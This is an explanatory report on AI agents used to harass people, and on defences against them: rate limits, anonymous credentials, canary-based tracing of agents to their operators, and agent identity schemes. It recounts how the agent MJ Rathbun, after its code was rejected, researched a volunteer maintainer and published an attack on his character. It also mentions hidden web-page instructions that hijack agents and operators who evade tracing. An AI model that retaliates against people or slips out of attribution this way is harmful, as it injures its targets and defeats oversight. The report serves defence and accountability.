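To limit each visitor, a website needs to recognise when someone has used up their allowance, but it does not need their name. Anonymous credentials are digital proofs designed for this. The best-known system, Privacy Pass, dates from 2018 and originally spared Tor network users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs.

In Privacy Pass, an organisation first vouches for the user. For agents, Cloudflare suggests that this could be the AI platform, which might allow each logged-in user 100 tokens an hour. These tokens are digital vouchers, and the user gets one in four steps:

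1. The user's software chooses a long random number and disguises it.
2. A server called the issuer signs the disguised number.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The agent gives the number and signature to a website, which checks that the signature is genuine and that nobody has used the number there before.

The issuer never sees the original number, so it cannot later recognise the token. The website learns that an approved user sent the request but not which one. The limit works only if the platform restricts how many tokens each user gets. Cloudflare argues that the platform has a reason to do so, because the issuer could stop trusting it.

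Simple tokens have some disadvantages. The issuer has to sign every one, and a website cannot cancel the remaining tokens of a user who misbehaves. Two newer designs address different parts of this problem:

| System | What the user's software holds | What the website checks | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | Single-use tokens | The signature is valid and the token is unused | Which user received the token |
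| Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) | One credential for a fixed number of uses at each site | The credential is valid and the limit has not been reached | Who the user is and which visits belong together |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) | One credential with a balance | Enough balance remains | Who the user is and the exact balance |

ARC saves the issuer a lot of work. In Cloudflare's measurements, its server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue one credential for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 separate tokens of a fast type. However, each use takes more computing, and a website still cannot cancel the credential. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026), an IETF draft by employees of Apple and Cloudflare, describes how to issue ARC credentials.

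Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work like a token bucket held by the user. At each visit, the website deducts credits from the hidden balance and returns an updated credential. It can deduct more for a suspicious request, or return no credential, which ends the user's access. In Cloudflare's demonstration, an agent received three credits and spent one each time it fetched a pizzeria's menu. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* lists Cloudflare and Google as exploring ACT to limit AI agents.

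### Who would issue the credentials

The issuer, which vouches for users, needs a way to limit how many credentials each person gets, and websites have to trust its checks. In the current versions of ARC and ACT, the issuer and the website also need to share a secret key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only on websites that use Cloudflare, which favours large companies.

Mozilla is especially worried about giving device makers the power to vouch for visitors to websites. Google proposed in effect to let websites check which browser and operating system a visitor was using, but abandoned the plan in 2023. Apple introduced a more private system in 2022, but it requires a device that follows Apple's rules about acceptable software. If many websites required this kind of check, people with other devices could lose access to them.

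On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare and the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a plan with more possible issuers (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). Any website that has a relationship with a user could vouch for that person. For example, a company that sells VPN connections, which hide a user's network address, could vouch for its subscribers. A second organisation, the moderator, would accept this endorsement and keep track of the allowance. The moderator could be the website itself or a company that serves many websites.

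The moderator would know only that an organisation on its trusted list had vouched for the user. It could not tell a paid subscription from a free account, so every user would have to start with an allowance low enough for the least reliable organisation on the list. An agent could use its user's credential, and its behaviour would then affect the user's access. Alternatively, the agent's operator could vouch for it. Mozilla described all this in June as a sketch that still needed thorough security and privacy analysis.

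Anonymous credentials would not automatically stop subscription bombing. A limit of one sign-up per site would still allow a thousand sign-ups across a thousand sites. A PACT moderator that served all those sites could count the sign-ups together, which no central body can do today. But this would give a few moderators a great deal of influence over the web, a risk that Mozilla acknowledges.

The credentials also limit requests per requester, not per recipient, so 40 agents with valid credentials could still write to the same professor. Rescorla and Barnes say their design does not support blocking particular bots or checking what each one has done. Such a credential could slow a harasser down without helping the target find out who the harasser is.

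### The burden on honest visitors

Every extra step affects far more honest people than harassers. If the 94 percent human success rate in Zhang and colleagues' test applied to a form with 10,000 genuine visitors, about 600 would fail on the first attempt. That rate comes from only two people, and it doesn't measure how someone who is blind, has a tremor or has trouble remembering instructions would do.

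Harder puzzles could make this worse. Liu and colleagues designed theirs around tasks that current agents do poorly, such as interpreting depth and motion, remembering earlier steps and moving objects precisely on the screen. Many disabled people find the same tasks difficult or impossible. Checking how visitors solve a puzzle may also disadvantage people who use a keyboard or special equipment instead of a mouse. Some disabled people may want an agent to fill in forms because they cannot easily do it themselves, and a CAPTCHA would stop that agent too.

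Cloudflare reports that people on phones have particular trouble with CAPTCHAs and that VPN users are more likely to be blocked. According to Mozilla, websites that cannot tell a personal agent from an abusive one often block both. hCaptcha says that most visitors to its paying customers' sites notice nothing, because its software assesses them in the background. But checks based on technical signals can misjudge people who use a VPN or change their browser's settings.

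Websites can reduce the burden on visitors by starting with measures that require no action from them. Almost nobody who fills in a form would notice a cap on messages to one recipient, and a website could show a CAPTCHA only when the number of submissions suggests an attack. It should then offer another route, such as a phone number, for people who cannot solve the puzzle. Confirmed opt-in is easier for most people than a visual puzzle, but some of Zendesk's customers objected that it shuts out users who have lost access to their email.

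Anonymous credentials might eventually spare many people these steps, including those who use agents. In PACT, however, a visitor without an endorsement from a trusted organisation would still have to solve a CAPTCHA, create an account or log in through another service. People with few subscriptions or online accounts would therefore be the most likely to face these steps.

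## Tracing an agent to its operator

Caps and confirmation steps can limit harm without identifying who caused it. To stop the agent or hold someone responsible, the target usually needs attribution, which means linking an agent's observed action to its operator. Outsiders could not do this in the best-known case of an agent attacking a person. The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously.

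### MJ Rathbun's attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular code library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. The change responded to a task labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh explains on The Shamblog that he had prepared the task to give beginners practice, and that describing it had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. Matplotlib also required a person to be involved in any new code, so he rejected the submission.

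The agent then researched his background and published an attack on his character, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. The post of about 1,100 words, on the agent's own website, accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent linked to the post when replying to the rejection. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link to its post rather than to his account of events. He did not think these readers were foolish, since the post was well written and few people have time to check every claim they read.

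Shambaugh compiled the agent's public GitHub activity using a method a reader had sent him. He reports on The Shamblog that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. A person is unlikely to stay active that long, so software was probably doing the work, though someone could have sent it an instruction at any point.

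### What the operator said

Nobody claimed the agent at first. Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether it was one of theirs, and six days after the attack its operator came forward. In the account The Shamblog reproduces, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix mistakes in scientific software. It had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator had switched between models from several vendors, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

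The operator claimed to have supervised the agent mainly with replies of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said they had responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

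The operator also published the agent's "soul" document, a file in plain English that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. It also told the agent not to be an asshole, and it did not mention attacking anybody. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

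Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his own odds for each:

| What may have happened | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval | 75% | It worked faster than a person could, and its writing style differed from the operator's |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout, stayed silent for six days and remained anonymous |
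| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and many people had posed as agents on Moltbook |

These odds are one person's judgment, though he explains his reasons in detail. Within the 75 percent, he thought the operator had probably written some of the combative lines and the agent had added or changed others. An operator who tells an agent never to back down and then doesn't monitor it is careless, even if they didn't want anyone attacked.

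Most of the operator's account remains unverified. The operator could have invented the soul document, and the agent's public GitHub activity is the only independent record of what it did. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* lists the operator as unknown and says nobody has identified the underlying model. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and argues that people often exaggerate what such agents do by themselves. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

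The operator's messages to the agent would settle much of this. If the account is true, those messages passed through the servers of several model vendors. Shambaugh could not know which vendors to ask, and the vendors had no way to tell which of their customers he was complaining about.

### Connecting the target's evidence with the vendor's

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect the target's evidence with the AI vendor's. The target can see the agent's emails, posts or form entries, but not the vendor account behind them. The vendor can see the text that enters and leaves its model, and which account sent it, but usually not what the agent did with the result. For example, the vendor's logs may contain a draft of an insulting email but no record of whether anyone received it.

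Even large companies have trouble tracing an agent to its operator. In 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI separately noticed strange behaviour in one of its tests. Hugging Face could not tell from the attack that OpenAI was responsible, and the connection became clear only when the two investigations came together.

The proposed method relies on a canary, which is distinctive content placed where an agent will read it, so that it can later be found in a vendor's logs. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, handles the request on the target's behalf. Suppose an agent keeps sending someone unwanted emails and reads the replies:

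1. The target reports the emails to the authority.
2. The authority puts a canary, such as an invented case number, in a reply to the agent and records when the agent reads it.
3. The authority sends the canary to each participating vendor, along with a short time window around that moment.
4. Each vendor searches the text that its customers sent to its models during the window.
5. A vendor that finds the canary looks up the account. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account or, with the proper legal process, give the authority the customer's details.

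The authority asks every vendor, so it does not need to know in advance which one the agent uses. Rathbun's operator used several vendors, but the one whose model read the canary could still have found the canary. That vendor would have had only its own part of the records, which might not have included the operator's instructions.

If nobody can write to the agent directly, the authority has to leave a canary where the agent is likely to go next. Chocron and colleagues point out that this is easiest when an agent keeps returning to one place, as it would in sustained harassment of one person. The authority also needs a signal that the agent has read the canary, such as an alert when something opens a file. If the agent never reads it, the search finds nothing, but nobody else comes under suspicion.

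### Exact words and recognisable meaning

The simplest canaries are exact strings of characters, such as a random reference number or an unusual file name. A vendor can find one with an ordinary text search, and a long random number is very unlikely to appear in anyone else's session by chance.

However, an exact string can be lost in ordinary use. If an agent answers the phone, its speech recognition software may transcribe the number incorrectly. An agent that reads web pages may receive only a summary of each one, and an agent in a long conversation may replace earlier messages with a shorter version. Chocron and colleagues therefore also propose canaries that depend on meaning. On a phone call, these could be the caller's mood, manner of speaking and choice of topic, which would still be recognisable in a summary.

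Many callers are angry, so one such characteristic identifies nobody. The authority instead draws a random combination from a long list and keeps it secret from the operator. In the experiments with conversations, the list had 30 writing habits. The number of ways to choose five of them is:

30! ÷ (5! × 25!) = 142,506

The vendor uses software to estimate which of the chosen characteristics appear in each session. It counts a session as a match if the software finds at least a set number, such as three of the five, because the agent or the software may miss some. If the vendor requires more, fewer innocent sessions match, but it is also more likely to miss the right one.

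### Results and search costs

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. They had a model write 200,000 twelve-message conversations on everyday topics. They placed canaries in 10,000 web pages from a public archive. They also had an agent attempt 15 hacking exercises on practice websites they had built.

Exact strings worked almost perfectly when the text reached the model unchanged. In the researchers' simulation, the vendor's search recovered every reference number they had put in a conversation and every random identifier they had put in a practice website's responses. On web pages, the result depended on whether the string survived the agent's preparation of the page. Simple text extraction kept nearly all the visible strings. When a language model extracted the text, the eight types of string that survived best each got through more than 60 percent of the time.

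Canaries that depend on meaning produced more errors. The table gives a looser and a stricter rule for each setting:

| Setting | Characteristics planted | Number needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
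| Hacking exercises | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

Even a small share of wrong matches matters when a vendor searches many sessions. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the time window, the looser rule would wrongly match about 150 of them and the stricter rule about 20. The stricter rule would also miss the right conversation about a fifth of the time. Either rule would leave multiple suspects, so Chocron and colleagues have the vendor return a ranked list for somebody to investigate.

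The authority could shorten the list by repeating the procedure with a new combination. If the errors were independent and the same 10,000 accounts were active both times, the expected number of innocent accounts that matched twice under the stricter rule would be:

10,000 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.04

If the errors were independent, the right account would match both times in about 62 percent of cases (0.79 × 0.79). In practice they would not be fully independent, because someone with an unusual writing style might match more often than other people, but two matches would still be much better evidence than one.

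The figures have other limits. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the canaries easier to find. The hacking tests had only 150 unmarked sessions for measuring errors, so one wrong match changes the error rate by about 0.7 percentage points. None of the tests used a vendor's real logs.

The rates in the table are for operators who do nothing to avoid attribution. When the simulated operator resisted, the results varied widely. In one comparison, the share of marked web pages that were found fell from 97 to 94 percent, but for conversations it fell from 96 to 19 percent. The method therefore looks much more dependable for careless operators than for determined ones, though resisting could also make an agent worse at its task.

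The time needed to search for an exact string grows in proportion to the number of sessions, as Chocron and colleagues found with collections of 2,000 to 13,000 documents. Searching tokens, the units of text that models process, was about twice as fast as searching characters. Limiting the search to a time window saves much more time. If a vendor's traffic is spread evenly over the day, a ten-minute window covers 1/144 of the day's sessions. A canary that depends on meaning takes more computing because the vendor has to run a small model on every session in the window, but vendors already use similar software to check for unsafe content.

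### When the method fails or finds the wrong person

The protocol covers open-weight models that a hosting company runs for its customers. Like a vendor's own monitoring, it does not cover agents that run entirely on the operator's computer. Shambaugh worried about this kind of agent because the large AI companies' restrictions do not apply to it.

Some agents also read nothing that a target can change. For example, an agent may send a message without reading the reply, or place an order and stop. The authority then has no good place to put a canary unless it can predict which website the agent will visit next.

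The vendor also has to keep logs long enough, search them accurately and not tell the customer about the request. It pays for the search, but most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Internet providers had a similar reason to put off checking the return addresses on internet traffic. A vendor has some interest in removing abusive customers, but the protocol will not trace any agent whose vendor declines to take part.

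A search for a canary also covers the sessions of everyone else who used the model during the period searched. Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor run the search itself, so that the authority does not see unrelated conversations. But a canary reveals who read something, and reading is usually innocent. A government could put one on a web page about a protest and ask vendors whose agents had visited. The proposal therefore allows requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, and requires the vendor to record each request so that others can check it later. How well this protects people depends on who decides which bodies and reasons qualify.

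A match can also mislead an honest investigator, because it shows only that an account's model received the canary, not that the account's agent harassed anyone. Many people discussed the attack on Shambaugh online, and he asked several chatbots to research it. If GitHub had placed a canary in the public discussion of the rejected code, it might have appeared in his sessions as well as the agent's. Placing the canary in a private reply to the agent makes this confusion much less likely, and a short time window also helps. Before anyone suspends or names a customer, a person should compare the rest of the session with what the agent did.

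The account holder may also not be the person most at fault. Someone can hide instructions in a web page that make a visiting agent misbehave, and tracing the agent would then lead to its operator rather than to whoever wrote them. The trace would still identify the agent that needs to be stopped.

### Floods that arrive through a relay

In a reflected flood, such as subscription bombing, the target receives messages only from the relays. If the target puts a canary in a reply to a newsletter, the agent does not see it.

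The relay would have to hold the evidence. It could show each visitor a different reference number beside the form and store that number with the time and the email address the visitor entered. If the address's owner complained, the relay could look up the number and pass it to an authority, which would ask the vendors to search their logs for it. The relay would have to do this for every visitor, because it cannot know in advance which sign-up will be malicious. The owner would also need to complain in time, because a vendor might already have deleted its logs after a delay as long as the one before the Philadelphia police heard about the false tip.

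Most small websites would never set this up, but a large flood needs only one relay that has. If a share q of all relays keep such records, and an agent picks R relays without regard to this, the chance that at least one of them has a record is:

1 − (1 − q)^R

If only one relay in a hundred keeps records, a flood through 500 relays has about a 99 percent chance of using at least one that does. A single pizza order uses only one relay, so its chance is 1 percent. Using many relays gets around the rate limit at each one, but it also gives the target more chances to find evidence.

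The target would still have to find the relay that kept the record, and ProPublica got few answers when it wrote to blog owners in 2017. Large companies that send newsletters for others would be better placed to keep these records because they already have staff who deal with abuse. The search would still find nothing if the attacker had used an ordinary script, because no model would have read the page. This may well be the usual result for floods like those Payer and Wüest studied.

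### When the vendor notices first

A vendor can also find a harasser without a canary or a complaint, if it notices alarming messages from a customer. In May 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man in Palm Beach County, Florida, who had described to ChatGPT his plans to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, a local report that cites court records, says the messages covered about two months, and that in them the man claimed to have bought weapons and described how he tracked her.

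The FBI passed the information to the county sheriff's office. Detectives compared the conversations with anonymous harassing messages the woman had kept, and said they matched details unique to him. He had also called and texted her repeatedly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to making written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge gave him eight years of probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor, and barred him from contacting her or owning weapons.

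Here, too, investigators had to connect a vendor's records with a target's. But the vendor started with a known account and had to find out whether its customer was a danger to someone, whereas a canary search starts with a known harm and looks for the account. OpenAI could act before the man carried out his plan only because he had described it to a chatbot. An operator who tells an agent to fill in 500 sign-up forms may never mention that the address belongs to a former partner.

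OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week, but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It is also unclear from the total how many referrals involved harassment, or how many of the people were actually dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), which may make its decisions easier to judge.

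Anthropic has reported users as well. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports to police within six weeks, one about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa, a consultant who writes critically about chatbots, complains that Anthropic has not published a threshold for such reports. Without any public standard, customers cannot know when a company may send their private conversations to the police, though a precise threshold might help dangerous users stay just below it.

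A vendor may report a novelist who is writing about a stalker, or overlook a real stalker. In a California lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that OpenAI knew the man stalking her was dangerous. OpenAI responded that it had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and calms conversations down. The allegation shows that vendors who monitor conversations face a legal risk, since they may later have to explain why they did not act on what they saw.

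A vendor can close an operator's account, which would suit many cases that are too minor for the police. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, say that the company monitors use and that people who break its rules may lose access. Closing the account might have done little about Rathbun, however, because the operator already had accounts with other vendors and could have kept the agent running on their models.

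### Intent and liability

Once investigators have identified an operator, their options depend largely on the operator's intent. The US federal cyberstalking law, section 2261A of title 18, applies to anyone who acts with intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate another person, or to watch them for such a purpose. It also requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts with a continuing purpose. The conduct must put the person in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress.

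An operator who deliberately had an agent flood a former partner's mailbox for weeks could meet these conditions, because using software does not remove the intent. Prosecutors already bring such charges over conduct by phone and online. In March 2026, a Pennsylvania man pleaded guilty to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats after he travelled to several states and used his phone and other means of communication over about seven months (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking*).

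A careless operator does not intend to harass anyone. If Rathbun's operator told the truth, nobody decided to harass Shambaugh, and a prosecutor would have little basis for a cyberstalking charge. If the operator ordered the attack, they might have had that intent, but a single post and the comment linking to it may not amount to a course of conduct.

The vendor's logs could be as useful for establishing an operator's intent as for finding a name. They may show whether the operator told the agent to humiliate somebody or to fix software. The Florida man's conversations were evidence of intent because he had explained what he meant to do. Logs could also clear an operator whose agent had misunderstood a harmless request.

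The target of a careless operator mostly has to rely on a civil claim. Shambaugh could consider suing for defamation, since he found obvious factual errors in the agent's post. He would generally have to identify a false statement of fact that harmed his reputation, and a court may well treat "gatekeeping" as an opinion, which the law protects. If the court regarded him as a private individual, he would usually need to show only that the operator was negligent, and letting an agent publish posts about real people without reading them would support that. But a court might regard a maintainer as a public figure in a dispute about his own project. He would then need to show that the operator knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, which is difficult if the operator never read the post.

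*The AI agent that bit back*, an analysis of the case by the Berlin research institute HIIG, distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce harmful statements. It suggests that responsibility for the system may be more suitable when no person decided what the agent would say. A court would then look at choices such as using the combative soul document and not supervising the agent. This approach could also make the companies that produce agent software responsible, though they would argue they cannot foresee every operator's instructions.

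Defamation law does not help someone who has received a thousand unwanted newsletters, because nobody has published a false statement about them. They might sue for negligence, but American courts are often reluctant to award damages for annoyance or lost time without an injury or damage to property. In Payer and Wüest's example, the lost time was worth $38, far less than a lawyer would charge. A civil claim makes more sense when the harm is large, such as when someone loses a job or a business has to close its booking system for a week.

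In smaller cases, a warning to the operator may be more useful than a lawsuit, because the operator may not know what the agent is doing and can switch it off. A vendor could pass the warning on without telling the target who the operator is. The warning would also make it harder for the operator to claim ignorance later. Rathbun's operator knew about the criticism and still let the agent run for days. If the agent had attacked Shambaugh again in that time, a court would have had more reason to find the operator negligent, and a prosecutor might have asked whether the operator now wanted the attacks to continue.

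## Proposals for agent identity

An agent's messages do not show whose model it runs on, so a search for a canary has to cover every vendor. Several groups have proposed giving agents a verifiable credential, known as agent identity, that shows a website what the agent is or on whose behalf it acts. Depending on the proposal, the credential may name a company, identify one running agent, record a user's permission, or show only that some human is behind the request.

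### Labels that anyone can copy

Browsers and bots already normally send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. The software's developer chooses the text, and the website cannot check it. Some bots use the name of Google's search crawler because most websites let that crawler in, and Google has long published instructions for identifying the real one.

In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) give this weakness as one reason for a new system. They add that even an honest agent may send a browser's label, because some pages will not display properly without one. Network addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented computers, where the cloud company owns the address and little connects it to the customer using it.

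A dispute from August 2025 shows how hard it is to attribute traffic using such evidence. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of posing as an ordinary Chrome browser to fetch pages from websites that had blocked its named crawlers. It estimated the disguised traffic at three to six million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own names. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, which is a reason for some caution about its figures. A signature could have proved that the named requests came from Perplexity, but not who sent the ones that appeared to come from Chrome.

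### Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is the IETF's project for replacing these labels with signatures. Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, describe how it would work. Suppose a company's agent is about to fill in the gardening newsletter's form:

1. The company creates a pair of matching keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
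2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign the request, following RFC 9421, a 2024 internet standard for signing web messages. The signature covers the newsletter's domain name, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The newsletter's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks that it fits the signature.
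4. The server decides what to do with the request. It can count, limit, admit or block everything signed under that address, much as websites now do with network addresses.

The check can show that a signature is valid or invalid, or it can fail to reach a result, for example because the company's website is down. Meunier and Major advise websites to treat an unfinished check as one clue among several rather than as proof. They give the same advice about unsigned requests, which could come from a person, a script or an agent. A website can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

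The server has to check the key and its address as a pair. If it checked only the key, it could attribute a stranger's request to a well-known company, and that company would have no way to notice.

For harassment, the main gap is that a signature need not cover what the agent typed into the form. The company can add a digest, a short fingerprint of the content, but the draft does not require one because most automated requests only fetch pages. Without a digest, the signature shows only that the company's agent contacted the newsletter at about that time. The newsletter has to rely on its own records to show which email address the agent entered, and a company disputing the complaint could say those records were wrong. The digest seems worth the small amount of extra work for any form that sends something to another person.

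Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The IETF working group published its first official version of the draft on 1 September 2026, and that version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April, so it is running late.

Companies have started using signatures to identify agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Cloudflare checks signatures for its customers. Meunier and Major list add-ons for two common web server programs and signing tools in several programming languages. There seems to be no published count of the websites that check signatures, and most requests are still unsigned.

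### What a signature would change in a flood

If an agent that signs its requests enters one person's email address in 500 newsletter forms, each newsletter receives a single sign-up with a valid signature and has no reason to refuse it. The draft also doesn't include a way for websites to warn each other about an agent, so the target's mailbox fills up just as it would without signatures.

The target would have a much better chance of stopping the flood afterwards. If a few of the newsletters kept the signatures, their records would all name the same company, and the target could complain to that company instead of asking every vendor. The company could use the request times to find the session and the account behind it. When Jeff Larson of ProPublica asked nearly 500 blog owners for help in 2017, his best lead was an address on the Tor network.

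The signature would not name the user. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual because websites could use it to track that person. The target of the harassment would therefore depend on the company's willingness to act or on a court order.

Signatures might have helped more with Anthropic's accidental submissions. If the agents had signed the visa applications, the State Department could have identified the sender in May, rather than in October when Anthropic called. The Philadelphia police could have identified the sender of their tip in July. But someone would still have had to look at the submissions, and the police tip sat unread in a spam category.

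These identity proposals would have made almost no difference to the iLands emails. Web Bot Auth covers requests to websites, and email already has a way to confirm which domain a message comes from. Ernie Smith could see that all the iLands emails he received came from one domain, but they kept coming until the platform added a way to refuse them.

### Identifiers for individual agents

A company's signature does not distinguish one of its agents from another. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Chan and colleagues compare it to an aircraft's identifier, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same model. An agent's identifier could lead to the system's safety certificates, its record of past incidents, and someone who can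 shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where an agent can do a lot of damage, for example by contacting real people.

The company that provides the agent would normally issue the identifier. In the flood of 500 sign-ups, every newsletter's records would contain the same identifier, so the company could find the agent immediately and stop it without affecting other customers. A bulk email service that handles sign-ups for many newsletters could also limit that one agent, whereas a limit on the company's signature would restrict all of the company's users.

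With identifiers, Jeff Sebo could have seen whether the 40 emails he received from agents on iLands came from 40 different agents or from four persistent ones. The platform would then have known which limit to introduce. If each agent had written only once, no single agent would have been responsible for the volume of emails.

Identifiers work less well when people run agents themselves. If each vendor issued its own identifier, MJ Rathbun's would have changed whenever the operator switched models. The operator could have issued one instead, but websites would have had to trust an anonymous person to be truthful. Even so, a working contact address might have let Scott Shambaugh ask the operator to switch the agent off during the six days before the operator came forward.

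In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper, Chan and other colleagues treat identifiers as one part of a larger system that would also connect agents to legally responsible people or companies and provide ways to detect and undo harm. An identifier is of little use to a target of harassment if it doesn't lead to anyone who can be held responsible.

### Permission from a user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent show who sent it and what that person allowed. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. An identity provider, such as the company behind that account, vouches for the user, and the agent's provider vouches for the agent. The user then issues a signed permission that links the agent to the user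 and states what the agent may do and for how long.

At the Melbourne gym, the permission might have read "book and cancel this customer's own classes", which would not have covered removing a stranger from the waiting list. But the gym's software would have had to check the permission before making the change, and it already failed to check who was allowed to change a booking.

This proposal could prevent an email flood, not only help trace it. Sign-in systems commonly pass on an email address that the identity provider has verified, and a newsletter could accept only that address from an agent. An agent that entered a neighbour's address would then get an error message, and the neighbour would receive nothing, whereas confirmed opt-in always sends the neighbour at least one email.

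The same rule would stop an assistant from registering a colleague for a conference and would force people to reveal who they are to get a free newsletter. It would also work poorly for deliveries, because people often order food for someone else and identity providers usually do not know where people live.

The permission also has to be precise enough for software to enforce. The agents that sent letters of appreciation in December 2025 had the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and no website could check whether an action fit that goal. South and colleagues propose translating instructions in ordinary language into exact rules that people can inspect. An operator who wants to harass someone will grant the permission, but the record of who granted it and what they allowed would help to establish intent.

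### Proof that a person is behind a request

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach. The proposed credential would show a website that its holder is a real person and reveal nothing else. A government or another trusted organisation would issue one credential to each applicant, after checking that the applicant is a person and does not already have one from that issuer. The holder would have a different pseudonym at each website, and the websites could not link the pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help.

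A website could then limit each person instead of each account. If the company that sent 81,000 confirmation emails in two weeks in 2016 had allowed each person ten sign-ups a day, one attacker could have caused only 140 of them. The holder can also let an agent use the credential, which would show the website that a person is behind the agent without revealing who.

However, the privacy protection helps an attacker who uses many websites. Someone who signed up once for each of 500 newsletters would appear under 500 pseudonyms that nobody could connect. Anonymous rate-limited credentials have a similar gap when each website keeps its own count. People could also lend or sell their credentials, and one person might hold several if several organisations issue them.

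| Proposal | What the website learns | Who vouches for it | Effect on a flood through 500 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which company signed the request | The company, through its own website | The emails arrive, but the target knows where to complain |
| Agent identifiers | Which running agent sent it | Usually the agent's provider | The provider can quickly find and stop the agent |
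| Authenticated delegation | Which user gave permission, and for what | An identity provider, the agent's provider and the user | Sites can refuse any address except the user's own |
| Personhood credentials | That a distinct person is behind it | A government or other issuer | Repeated sign-ups at one site stop, but single ones at many sites do not |

The proposals can work together. For example, Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other specifications, so an agent could sign a request and attach a user's permission. But each addition gives websites more information about the people who use agents.

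### NIST's work on standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far mostly gathered opinions. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should be permanent or change with each task, and how to issue, update and cancel an agent's keys. In its call for comments, which closed on 2 April, NIST (2026) also asked how to keep hidden instructions on a web page from taking over an agent.

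NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement of a conference talk. NIST has used them to shape a planned project to demonstrate how identification could work in practice.

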